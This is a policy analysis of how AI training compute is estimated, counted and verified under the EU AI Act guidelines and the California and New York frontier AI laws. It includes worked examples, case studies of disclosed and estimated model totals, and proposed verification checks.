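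A hardware-based estimate must use a peak speed and a utilisation that refer to the same precision. Suppose an outsider knew only that DeepSeek had used 2.664 million chip-hours and assumed a utilisation of 50 per cent, as the Commission does in its examples. The estimate would be 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP with the 16-bit peak speed and 9.5 × 10^24 with the 8-bit peak speed. The second figure is just below the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues advise using the peak speed for each phase's own precision. If a chip handles jobs with different precisions at once, they recommend the peak speed for the smallest format, although this may overstate the total.

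Counting all precisions equally makes sense if the resulting models are about equally capable. DeepSeek tested this with two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and the loss with 8-bit training stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with 16-bit training. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can therefore reach a threshold in as little as half the chip time, with a model nearly as good as one trained on the same number of 16-bit operations.

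**Integer operations.** The US state laws also count integer operations and the EU's threshold does not, but this makes almost no difference at present because developers train their models mainly with floating-point numbers.

Researchers are already experimenting with other kinds of arithmetic. BitNet, for example, restricts most parameters to a single bit, so that the chip can replace many multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 could then fall as low as 0.16 for a large model, but they derived this number from energy use, not from a count of operations. If each addition still counts as one operation, removing the multiplications can at most halve the total.

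**Recomputed activations.** During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Recomputing all of them amounts to a second forward pass and raises the factor from 6 to 8. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* quotes a formula that uses the factor of 8 and that engineers use to predict training time.

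The EU guidelines let providers leave out recomputation, since it saves memory without improving the model. This exclusion can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. A run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would come to 1.07 × 10^25 with full recomputation, which is above the EU's 10^25 threshold. To exclude recomputation, a provider that measures the operations its chips performed has to subtract the repeated ones, whereas the architecture-based formula never includes them. DeepSeek recomputed only a few parts of the network that take little compute, so counting recomputation would hardly change its total.

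**Attention in long texts.** Attention can account for a larger share of operations in later training stages than in pretraining. DeepSeek pretrained its model on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, then used two short phases to extend the length to 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The batch sizes in its report imply that these phases covered about 126 billion tokens. By the simple formula, they required 0.9 per cent as many operations as pretraining, but they took 4.5 per cent as many chip-hours. Attention explains much of the gap. Erben and colleagues recommend more detailed formulas if developers start to train mainly on texts longer than 100,000 tokens.

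**Generating training data.** The factor of 6 covers only the tokens that a model learns from. In reinforcement learning, the model must first generate its answers, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token because there is no backward pass. If the model then learns from every answer once, the total is about eight operations per active parameter for each token instead of six.

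The total rises further when the developer discards most of the answers. In one of the Commission's examples, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If the samples are equally long and the model that generates them is the same size as the one being trained, generation takes more than three times as many operations as training.

In some systems, generating the training data uses almost all the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and searched many possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while learning from the move took 10^11 FLOP. An estimate that covered only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the total.

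Generation also makes hardware-based estimates harder. Zhao and colleagues explain that a chip producing text one token at a time is often limited by memory speed, so much of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. A developer that applied its pretraining utilisation to the hours spent on generation would probably overstate the total. Whether these operations count at all depends on the law's definitions.

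### How well the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so the gap was much larger for some models. They also cite earlier work that found the methods agreed within a factor of two.

An average gap of a factor of 1.4 is small compared with the tenfold difference between the EU and US thresholds, but it is larger than the Commission's 30 per cent margin. A provider that reported the lower of two such estimates would be outside the margin if the higher one were correct. Providers should be able to produce more accurate estimates than this comparison suggests, because they have complete records of their own runs.

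Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both estimates and average them, so that a large gap between them would alert the regulator to a possible error. If only one method is used, they prefer the hardware-based estimate, which is simple and reveals less about how a company trains its models. However, if a law counts only some techniques, this method can't separate their operations from the rest. The Commission did not adopt the proposal for two estimates, and a provider can submit just one.

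The hardware-based and architecture-based estimates can agree without independently confirming each other. Developers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens they process per second and the number of operations the model's architecture requires per token. If they use that utilisation in the hardware-based formula, the result is bound to match the architecture-based estimate.

A better test is to count the operations on the chip itself. *AIPerf* did this for ResNet-50, a small image-recognition network, using an Nvidia measurement tool. The tool recorded 3.12 × 10^16 operations for one pass through the training data, about 6 per cent more than the 2.95 × 10^16 calculated from the network's design.

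The Commission's example of a model with one billion parameters shows how large the gap can be when someone has to guess the utilisation. The hardware-based estimate was 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which under the architecture-based formula would require about 110 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex. *UberWeb* lists 9 trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has the same number of parameters and may be the same model.

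If the two are the same, the estimates differ by a factor of 12. Utilisation may have been far below 50 per cent, or the chip-hours may have included other work. The threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model, lies between the two estimates.

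## What each law includes in the total

The EU and the US states count different operations, so the same training run can have different totals under their laws. The European Commission's guidelines list what a provider should include and what it may leave out. California and New York address this in one sentence, which mentions the later stages of training but not data generation or discarded runs.

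Rules on how to count training compute are recent. President Biden's executive order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards its 10^26 threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only one public set of guidelines on counting compute, which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, had published in 2024.

### The EU guidelines

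Recital 111 of the AI Act defines cumulative training compute as the computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model). Heim and Koessler suggest that legislators added this because training in several stages makes the total ambiguous.

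The European Commission's guidelines turn the recital into a general rule. Providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly changes its parameters. That includes reinforcement learning, although neither the recital nor the rule mentions it. Providers may leave out the compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that scores the main model's answers. The guidelines don't address the compute used to run the reward model, but the general rule seems to include it because the scores shape the final model.

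The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including samples the provider discards, unless the data are publicly accessible. It made this exception because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. As worded, the exception also covers synthetic data that a provider publishes itself, so a provider could lower its total by publishing its data.

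Most failed runs and small experiments do not count. A provider may exclude compute that improved the model only through lessons people learnt, such as research that led to a more efficient training method. The Commission also gives the example of failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the provider discards. Its examples do not include an abandoned pretraining run, but the same reasoning would exclude one if none of its parameters or data end up in the final model. Providers may also leave out safety tests and other evaluations, since these measure the model without improving it.

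The exclusion for experiments is harder to apply when no person interprets the results. For example, a program might compare hundreds of small runs and automatically set the data mix for the main run. The small runs would then contribute to the model's capabilities, and the provider could not easily claim that they did so only through what people learned from them.

A provider that merges several models by combining their parameters must add up the compute used to train all of them. If it starts training from an existing model's parameters instead of random ones, it must also count the compute used to train that model. In distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, the provider may leave out the compute used to train the teacher. It must still count the compute the teacher used to generate the outputs, which is small by comparison, unless the outputs are public.

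The guidelines use a narrower count for the 10^23 FLOP threshold, which indicates a general-purpose model. They include only compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. A model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP of pretraining and 3 × 10^22 FLOP of synthetic data generation would have a cumulative total of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but only the pretraining seems to count towards the threshold, which would leave the model below it.

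The period over which compute counts is less clear. The recital refers to activities before deployment, but the Commission expects a provider whose estimate is below 10^25 to keep monitoring the model's compute throughout its life, including after release. The Commission treats everything the provider later builds on one large pretraining run as the same model. But if a company makes two products from one base model, each with its own reinforcement learning, the annex on calculating compute does not specify whether to count both rounds of reinforcement learning toward one total.

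The guidelines do not bind providers. They set out the interpretation the Commission will use in enforcement, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission says its list of exclusions may change as technology develops.

### The sentence in the state laws

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) counts "integer or floating-point operations". The total must cover the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" the developer makes to an existing foundation model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording, and Illinois uses nearly the same definition.

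This wording settles more than Biden's order did. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning clearly count, and unlike the EU recital, the sentence has no cut-off at deployment. A developer that keeps training a model could therefore cross the threshold months after releasing it. However, neither legislature defined "material modifications", and neither law has a rule on synthetic data, failed runs, experiments or merging.

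The uncertainty about synthetic data probably matters most. Synthetic data arguably counts because SB 53 covers any foundation model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and a developer that generates data for a training run is using those operations to train the model. The word "include" in American statutes also usually introduces a list that is not exhaustive. The argument against counting it is that data generation normally happens before the run, often on a different model, and does not modify anything. The California legislature could also have copied the EU's recital, which names synthetic data and was already law when the legislature wrote SB 53.

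Failed runs and small experiments probably fall outside the state laws, because their text refers to "the original training run", in the singular, and a discarded model is not the one the developer releases. The laws are less clear when a run goes wrong halfway and the developer resumes from a saved copy. The discarded stretch could be part of the original run or a separate failure.

How to count merged models is also uncertain. If a developer averages the parameters of two models that each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the EU total is 1.2 × 10^26. In California, the merger might count as a material modification, but averaging takes very little computing, so the total passes 10^26 only if both earlier runs count as the original training run.

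The state laws appear to count an earlier developer's compute toward the model's total but not toward the total of the company that modifies it. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another downloads it and adds 2 × 10^25. The sum is 1.1 × 10^26, so the resulting model appears to meet the definition of a frontier model. But the duties apply only to frontier developers, and a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power to train the model. Neither company qualifies, so on this reading nobody would have to publish a transparency report for the model.

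The EU guidelines have a separate rule for a company that modifies another company's model. The rule compares the compute used for the modification with one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

An early New York State Senate version of the state's bill defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, or any model distilled from such a model. A small distilled model would therefore have been covered regardless of how much compute its own training took. The amended law drops this provision but adds the sentence on fine-tuning and later modifications.

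Federal law could end up with the same gaps. *The Frontier Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill drafted in July 2026, repeats the state definition almost word for word, though it uses "substantial modification" instead of "material modifications". Its sentence on what compute to count also doesn't mention synthetic data.

New York can close the gaps more easily than California because its power to write rules under the RAISE Act could presumably extend to how developers count compute. In California, the legislature or a court may have to settle the question. The same wording could therefore come to mean different things in the two states.

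### The rules compared

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Training a reward model | Does not count | No rule, but may be part of "reinforcement learning" |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples, unless the data are public | No rule |
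| Failed or discarded runs | Does not count if only people learnt from them | No rule; probably does not count |
| Small experiments | Does not count if only people learnt from them | No rule; probably does not count |
| Models merged into the final one | Counts | No rule |
| Training by an earlier developer | Counts if the provider builds on the parameters; separate rule for modifying another company's model | Appears to count for the model but not for the company |
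| Training a teacher model | Does not count | No rule |
| Evaluations and safety tests | Does not count | No rule; probably does not count |

California's total can sometimes be higher than the EU's. If "computing for" reinforcement learning includes training the reward model, a developer must count that compute in California but can leave it out in the EU.

### One model with four totals

Suppose a developer keeps perfect records and knows exactly how many operations it spent on each activity:

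- 8 × 10^25 on pretraining
- 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning
- 1 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data, which it keeps private
- 3 × 10^25 on experiments that it discarded

| What counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 8.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning (narrow reading of the state laws) | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| The same plus synthetic data (EU guidelines, or a broad reading of the state laws) | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
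| Everything, including discarded experiments | 1.35 × 10^26 | Yes |

In the EU, the total is 1.05 × 10^26, more than ten times the threshold for systemic risk, so the choice of definition doesn't affect the outcome. In California, the definition determines whether SB 53 applies to the model. If synthetic data count, the model is a frontier model and the company has to publish a transparency report. Otherwise, the company has no duties under the law for this model.

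The same thing can happen in the EU with a model a tenth of the size. Its total under the guidelines would be 1.05 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If the developer published the synthetic data, the total would fall to 9.5 × 10^24 and the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply, although the model would be the same.

The discarded experiments are the second-largest item, and none of the laws clearly counts them. Leaving them out is simpler, because one experiment can inform many later models and a developer would otherwise have to divide that experiment's compute among them. But the experiments may be why the final run worked so well. A competitor that copied the published method and skipped the research could train an equally capable model, and both companies would report the same total if experiments were left out.

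The Commission's 30 per cent margin also makes it harder to reuse an EU figure elsewhere. A provider whose true total was 1.05 × 10^26 could in good faith report as little as 8.1 × 10^25 within that margin. That is accurate enough for the EU, since both figures are far above 10^25, but the reported figure would put the model below the Californian threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such margin.

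### How bank regulators measured a similar problem

Banking regulators have faced the same difficulty with a number that companies calculate themselves. A bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments, each multiplied by a percentage that reflects its risk. A €100 loan with a risk weight of 50 per cent counts as €50. Large banks may use their own models to estimate many of these weights, so two banks can hold the same loan and need different amounts of capital for it.

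In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, published two studies of how much the results differed. For the study on lending, it asked 32 large banks to assess the risk of the same set of governments, banks and companies. Because the borrowers were the same, any differences had to come from the banks' methods or their national rules, not from the quality of their loans.

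The Committee then calculated how a bank's capital ratio of 10 per cent would change if the bank replaced its own risk weights with the group's median. The ratio would have moved by up to 2 percentage points in either direction for the most extreme banks, and by less for most others. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but disagreed about how risky they were.

For the study on trading, published earlier that year, the Committee gave banks identical hypothetical portfolios and asked them to calculate the risk. Their answers also varied widely.

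In an equivalent exercise for AI, regulators would send several developers the same set of invented training records. Each record would give the number of chips, their running time, the model's design, the number of training tokens, the synthetic data, the merged parameters and the abandoned runs. Regulators would ask each developer for one total under the EU guidelines and another under the state laws, both broken down by activity.

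In a second round, the organisers would tell the developers exactly which activities to count. Any remaining spread would come from how the developers measure compute, and the reduction from the first round would show how much the definitions had contributed. The organisers should include several records close to a threshold, where small differences have legal effect.

The exercise would be easier than the banks' version in one respect, because the number of operations in a training run has a correct answer once everyone agrees on what to count. The organisers could record the operations on the chips during a small real run and compare each developer's estimate with the result. The Basel Committee could compare banks only with one another, since nobody knows the true risk of a loan in advance.

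No regulator appears to have run an exercise to test whether different companies would interpret a rule in the same way. The closest work is by Erben and colleagues, who compared two estimation methods on 23 real models, but they made all the estimates themselves, so they tested only the formulas. The Commission's worked examples do not test consistency between companies either. All eight apply a single formula to a model's published training figures, and none includes separate synthetic data generation, merged parameters or a discarded run.

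## Who reports the figure and what outsiders can estimate

Companies must report their training compute to the authorities in the EU, but not in California or New York, where each developer decides for itself whether its model exceeds 10^26 FLOP. Officials have little they can use to check a reported figure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither the EU's rules nor Biden's revoked executive order provided an independent technical way to verify reported compute. Outside researchers can estimate an undisclosed total, but often not precisely enough to tell whether it exceeds a threshold.

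### From the company to the Commission

In the EU, the first figure officials receive is usually a forecast. The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's cumulative compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks from then to notify the AI Office, which also offers guidance on how to notify.

The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain the method, including any approximations. Two figures suggest more precision than the guidelines require, because with the permitted margin of 30 per cent, the true total in this example could be from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25.

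The forecast can also be wrong, for example if the company extends the reinforcement learning. The notification rule in Article 52 of the Act does not mention a second notification when the total changes. However, the provider must keep its technical documentation up to date while the model is in use, so the final figure should appear there. Annex XI lists training compute, training time and energy consumption among the contents of that documentation.

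The code of practice includes a Model Documentation Form, where providers record the amount of training compute and how they measured or estimated it. Providers keep the completed form and hand over information from it when the AI Office or a national authority asks. Companies that build products on the model receive other parts of the form but not the compute entry.

The energy figure could help check the reported compute, because a run that used more electricity than its reported operations would need may have involved more compute than the provider reported. But Annex XI lets a provider that does not know its energy consumption estimate it from the computing resources it used. An error in the compute figure would then carry over into the energy figure.

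Officials know less about models below the threshold. A provider that estimates its training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP sends no notification, so the number stays in its documentation until someone requests it. An exempt open-source model may have no such documentation.

The Commission can demand information from any provider of a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, it can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. It can also evaluate a model directly, but tests of a finished model measure its capabilities, not how many operations went into training it.

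According to the guidelines, companies that don't follow the code may receive more requests for information because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, which does not contain the documentation form. Both still have to document their compute under the Act.

### Self-classification in California and New York

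The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not require developers to disclose their training compute to anyone. Even large developers can leave it out of the transparency report the bill requires, and a company does not have to notify the state that it has become a frontier developer.

Companies therefore classify themselves. The National Law Review advises them to determine whether their models and revenues meet the definitions, and to keep checking. A published transparency report doesn't prove that a model exceeded 10^26 FLOP, because developers also publish similar documents for smaller models.

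If a company wrongly decides its model is below the threshold, the state may have no filing that would reveal the mistake. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own safety frameworks, but it is unclear whether the ban covers a false compute figure. The law requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, but not the records behind a compute estimate.

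An employee could report the mistake, but SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only staff who assess or manage the risk of safety incidents, which may leave out the engineers who schedule the chips. The protections also apply only at frontier developers, so at a company with a single large model, the employee's protection could depend on the disputed figure itself. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, would still protect someone who reported a violation.

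*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to disclose evidence about risk and empowers the government to verify it. The paper lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California faces as it implements the law. SB 53 does not require companies to disclose training compute, so the state has no disclosure of it to verify.

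New York's RAISE Act doesn't require a compute figure either, but officials could add one without new legislation. Large frontier developers file a disclosure statement when they register and must renew it at least every two years. Under the New York State Senate text, the statement must contain all the information that the new office in the Department of Financial Services requires, so the office could ask for each model's total training compute and how it was calculated. The daily penalty for failing to register also applies to a developer that does not correct false information.

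But only companies that accept that they are large frontier developers will file the statement. A company that estimated its model's training compute at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP would not file, so the office would not see the calculation unless it had a separate rule for models near the threshold.

California's Department of Technology collected public comments until June 2026 for its review of the law's definitions, which covers how easily outsiders can check them. On its web page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department asked contributors to leave out confidential information and warned that it might publish their responses with their names. Developers therefore had little reason to submit unpublished compute figures.

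In November, California's state government recommended independent safety testing and verification throughout training, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Auditors with access throughout training might also be able to check how much compute a company used, but the recommendations are not yet law.

State Senator Josh Becker introduced a more specific bill on 7 December 2026. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, it would make large developers publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. The reports would cover all of a company's computing, so they would not necessarily give the total for any one model.

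### Whether one authority can use another's figure

The Commission treats the information it collects as confidential to protect trade secrets and public security. It must publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require the list to include compute figures. Outsiders could not be certain from the list whether a model exceeded 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can designate models trained with less compute, and the provider of an unlisted model may have successfully contested its classification.

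Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information, such as a compute figure filed in Brussels, with regulators outside the EU. They may do so only where necessary and only if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality.

The US state laws have no provisions on sharing compute figures. California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services may pass safety incident reports and certain whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. California's law does not mention foreign regulators. New York's office may send incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to "other governmental entities", which could include foreign ones.

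Both states exempt incident reports and internal risk assessments from their public records laws. If a developer voluntarily sent California the compute figure it had filed in the EU, the exemption would not cover it, and the developer would have to rely on the state's general trade secret protections.

Each state may designate a federal rule for reporting safety incidents as equivalent to its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then complies with the state's. Neither law extends this option to compute figures or to reports filed abroad.

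Even without legal standing, an EU figure could be good evidence in California if it is far enough from the threshold. If the reported total were 2.3 × 10^25, the true total would have to be more than four times as large for the model to exceed 10^26, and the Commission's margin allows a much smaller error than that. A reported total of 9 × 10^25 would not settle whether the model exceeds the threshold.

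### How much companies publish

Companies disclose less to the public than they did a few years ago. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies were least open about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2025 edition added companies and changed some indicators, so the fall is not entirely due to companies becoming more secretive.

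Meta published the total training compute for Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek published enough information to calculate it for V3. OpenAI withheld such details for GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't routinely publish totals for their leading models.

Partial disclosure can be enough to show whether a model crosses a legal threshold. OpenAI reported that training its open model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s. Even at the chips' full 16-bit speed, which no real run reaches, that comes to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training with 8-bit numbers would double the maximum to 1.5 × 10^25, but crossing the threshold would still have required about 67 per cent utilisation, which is above the usual range.

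### How outsiders estimate a total

Epoch AI uses the same two formulas as the Commission when a company has published enough information. Otherwise, it looks for indirect evidence of the missing quantities. News reports and company statements may include the size of a computing cluster and how long a training run took. A model's price and the speed at which it produces text give some indication of how many parameters it uses for each token, because chips have to read those parameters from memory as they generate text.

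GPT-4 is an example of such an estimate. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported that the model used about 280 billion parameters for each token and that OpenAI had trained it on 13 trillion tokens. The architecture-based formula gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP from those numbers. SemiAnalysis also reported that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at a utilisation of 32 to 36 per cent, which gives 1.9 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is in the same range. Both calculations rely on SemiAnalysis's account, which OpenAI has not confirmed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

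For some models, Epoch AI has only test scores, so it estimates their training compute by comparing those scores with the scores of models whose compute it knows. This method is weak because models differ widely in how much compute they need to reach a given score.

Epoch AI grades its database entries by confidence. It expects the true value to be within about a factor of 3 for an entry marked "confident", a factor of 10 for "likely" and a factor of 30 for "speculative". These ranges are wide compared with the gap between the EU and US thresholds. A "confident" estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP could mean a true value anywhere from 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the EU's threshold and possibly above California's. If the same estimate were marked "likely", the true value could also be below both thresholds.

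Companies seldom release the figures needed to check these estimates. DeepSeek did so for R1, the reasoning model it built from V3. In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning had cost about $1 million. That September, DeepSeek disclosed in *Nature* that the additional training had taken 147,000 chip-hours, which it valued at $294,000. If DeepSeek's figure is right, Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times the actual cost. One case cannot establish a typical error, but it shows how hard later training stages are to estimate from outside.

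### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's V3 report put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. When DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, many commentators compared this number with the billions that American companies were spending on AI. Critics said the figure had to be far too low.

Much of the argument was about different quantities. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion. Those estimates cover hardware the company owned or could use, whereas the $5.6 million covers the computing for one model's training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, argued that the reported cost was roughly in line with the steady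 fall in training costs.

The size of a company's chip fleet is a poor guide to the compute used in any one training run. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, which would have needed about 57 days to accumulate 2.788 million chip-hours. A fleet of 50,000 chips could have reached the same total in just over two days. SemiAnalysis's fleet estimate could therefore be correct without contradicting DeepSeek's figure.

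Outsiders can check only part of the V3 calculation. DeepSeek released the model's parameters, so anyone can confirm how many it uses for each token. The number of training tokens and the chip-hours are DeepSeek's own figures. Pretraining compute would have reached the EU's threshold only if DeepSeek had trained on about 45 trillion tokens, three times the number it reported. Hiding that many tokens is possible in principle, but DeepSeek would also have had to understate its chip-hours to keep the two figures consistent.

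DeepSeek left earlier experiments out of its figures. Including them would hardly change the EU total, but they matter to anyone who wants to know what it took to develop the model. In the material published with the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that it had also used A100 chips in preparatory work.

### The guess about Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without publishing its training compute. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, speculated that Anthropic had used around 10^27 FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's capabilities, quotes his guess, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

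Greenblatt based the number on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power. To reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, Anthropic would have needed the equivalent of about 325,000 H100s working on this run alone. But Anthropic, like DeepSeek, also uses its chips for other work, such as serving customers and running experiments, so an outsider who knew the exact size of its fleet would still have to guess how much of it was training this model.

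*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that 10^27 FLOP roughly matches Epoch AI's long-term trend for the largest training runs. That makes the guess plausible, but an industry-wide trend can't show how much compute one company used. The same analysis found no reliable compute estimates for other recent models to compare with the guess.

Outsiders can't determine Mythos Preview's training compute from its performance either. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the model scored about 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. A much larger training run could explain the jump, but so could better methods. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research and withheld the details.

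Greenblatt's guess is still of some use to a regulator. It would have to be 100 times too high for the model to fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only 10 times too high for it to fall below California's threshold of 10^26. If the guess is no more reliable than an entry Epoch AI marks as "speculative", the true total could be as low as 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but well below California's.

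## Technical ways to verify a reported figure

Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on companies' own figures for training compute. Researchers have proposed checking these figures against company records, cloud billing data, electricity use, saved copies of a model, or counters inside the chips. Inspectors could use some of these checks now, but the ones that rival countries would need most are the least developed.

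Verification has to establish whether the developer correctly counted the operations in each declared run and whether it declared every run. An inspector from another country also has to be able to check this without seeing trade secrets. A single check may not meet all three requirements. For example, an exact count of one run's operations doesn't show whether the developer left out a second run.

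The maturity ratings in this table come from Ansari, who assessed 20 hardware-level mechanisms:

| Check | Can it confirm a declared total? | Can it reveal undeclared runs? | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of workload logs | Yes, if the logs link each job to a model | Only on chips in the inventory | On-site audits are usable now |
| Cloud-provider records | They give an upper limit | Only on that provider's chips | Usable now |
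| Power and network measurements | Roughly | Yes, at large sites | Usable now for rough checks |
| Repeating part of a run from saved snapshots | Yes, for the training itself | Only on chips that log snapshots | Needs research and development |
| Counters built into chips | Yes, but they include operations the law may leave out | Only on chips that have them | Needs research and development |

### Audits of workload logs

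A workload log records the jobs that a company runs on its chips. An auditor would compare it with an inventory of the chips the company owns or rents. The logged jobs plus idle time should add up to the total chip-hours available in the period. If they don't, the company has to explain the difference.

Dean and Larsen proposed a detailed scheme of this kind in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* in November 2026. The company would log each job's chip-hours, chip type, time window and user. For a research or training job, it would also record the code, the data sets and any further jobs that the job started. The company would then convert its different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s, and use AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs by purpose.

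About every two weeks, an AI developer would publish the share of its computing used for each purpose, along with its method and an estimate of the error. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as not improving its models' capabilities. A third-party auditor would check the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version is not robust enough, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company were under strong pressure to mislead. They want to verify an agreed slowdown, in which companies move computing away from making models more capable. In their example, the share of computing used to improve capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent, so an error of 6 per cent would hardly matter.

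Checking compliance with a compute threshold requires more precision. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and an auditor can't account for 6 per cent of their time over 90 days. That is 13 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. The company could have used that time to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If it had about 540,000 chips, the same percentage could be enough to train a model above the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws.

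The scheme also measures chip-hours across the whole company, whereas the laws count operations for one model. To convert between them, an auditor would have to link each job to the model it contributed to and find out how heavily the chips were utilised. Even so, company logs are probably the best evidence of which operations a law counts. An electricity meter, for example, can't distinguish synthetic data generation, which counts in the EU if the data are private, from a discarded experiment, which usually doesn't.

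Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by putting the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, because a false statement there could carry a penalty. Companies would later move the disclosures to financial reports or to a regulation with stronger penalties.

Two months earlier, Anthropic proposed publishing similar information in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes compute allocation as one of three measurements that companies should report. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. This claim is more convincing for a company's total compute, since chips are physical objects with invoices, than for the allocation of that compute, which depends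 on how the company classifies its own projects.

### Reports from cloud providers

When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider already holds much of the evidence needed to check the reported figure. For billing and maintenance, it records which chips the customer used, for how long, how they were connected and how much power they drew. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' peak speed gives an upper limit on the number of operations they performed.

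With the upper limit alone, a provider could tell a regulator that many customers had not reached a legal threshold on its chips. A million H100-hours, for example, can't produce more than 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP even at the chip's full 8-bit speed, which is below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Ansari describes a proposal by the researchers Egan and Heim for providers to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold.

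For customers above the limit, the provider would need to know whether they were training a model. Researchers have built classifiers that infer this from power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one test on ten kinds of network design, the classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy.

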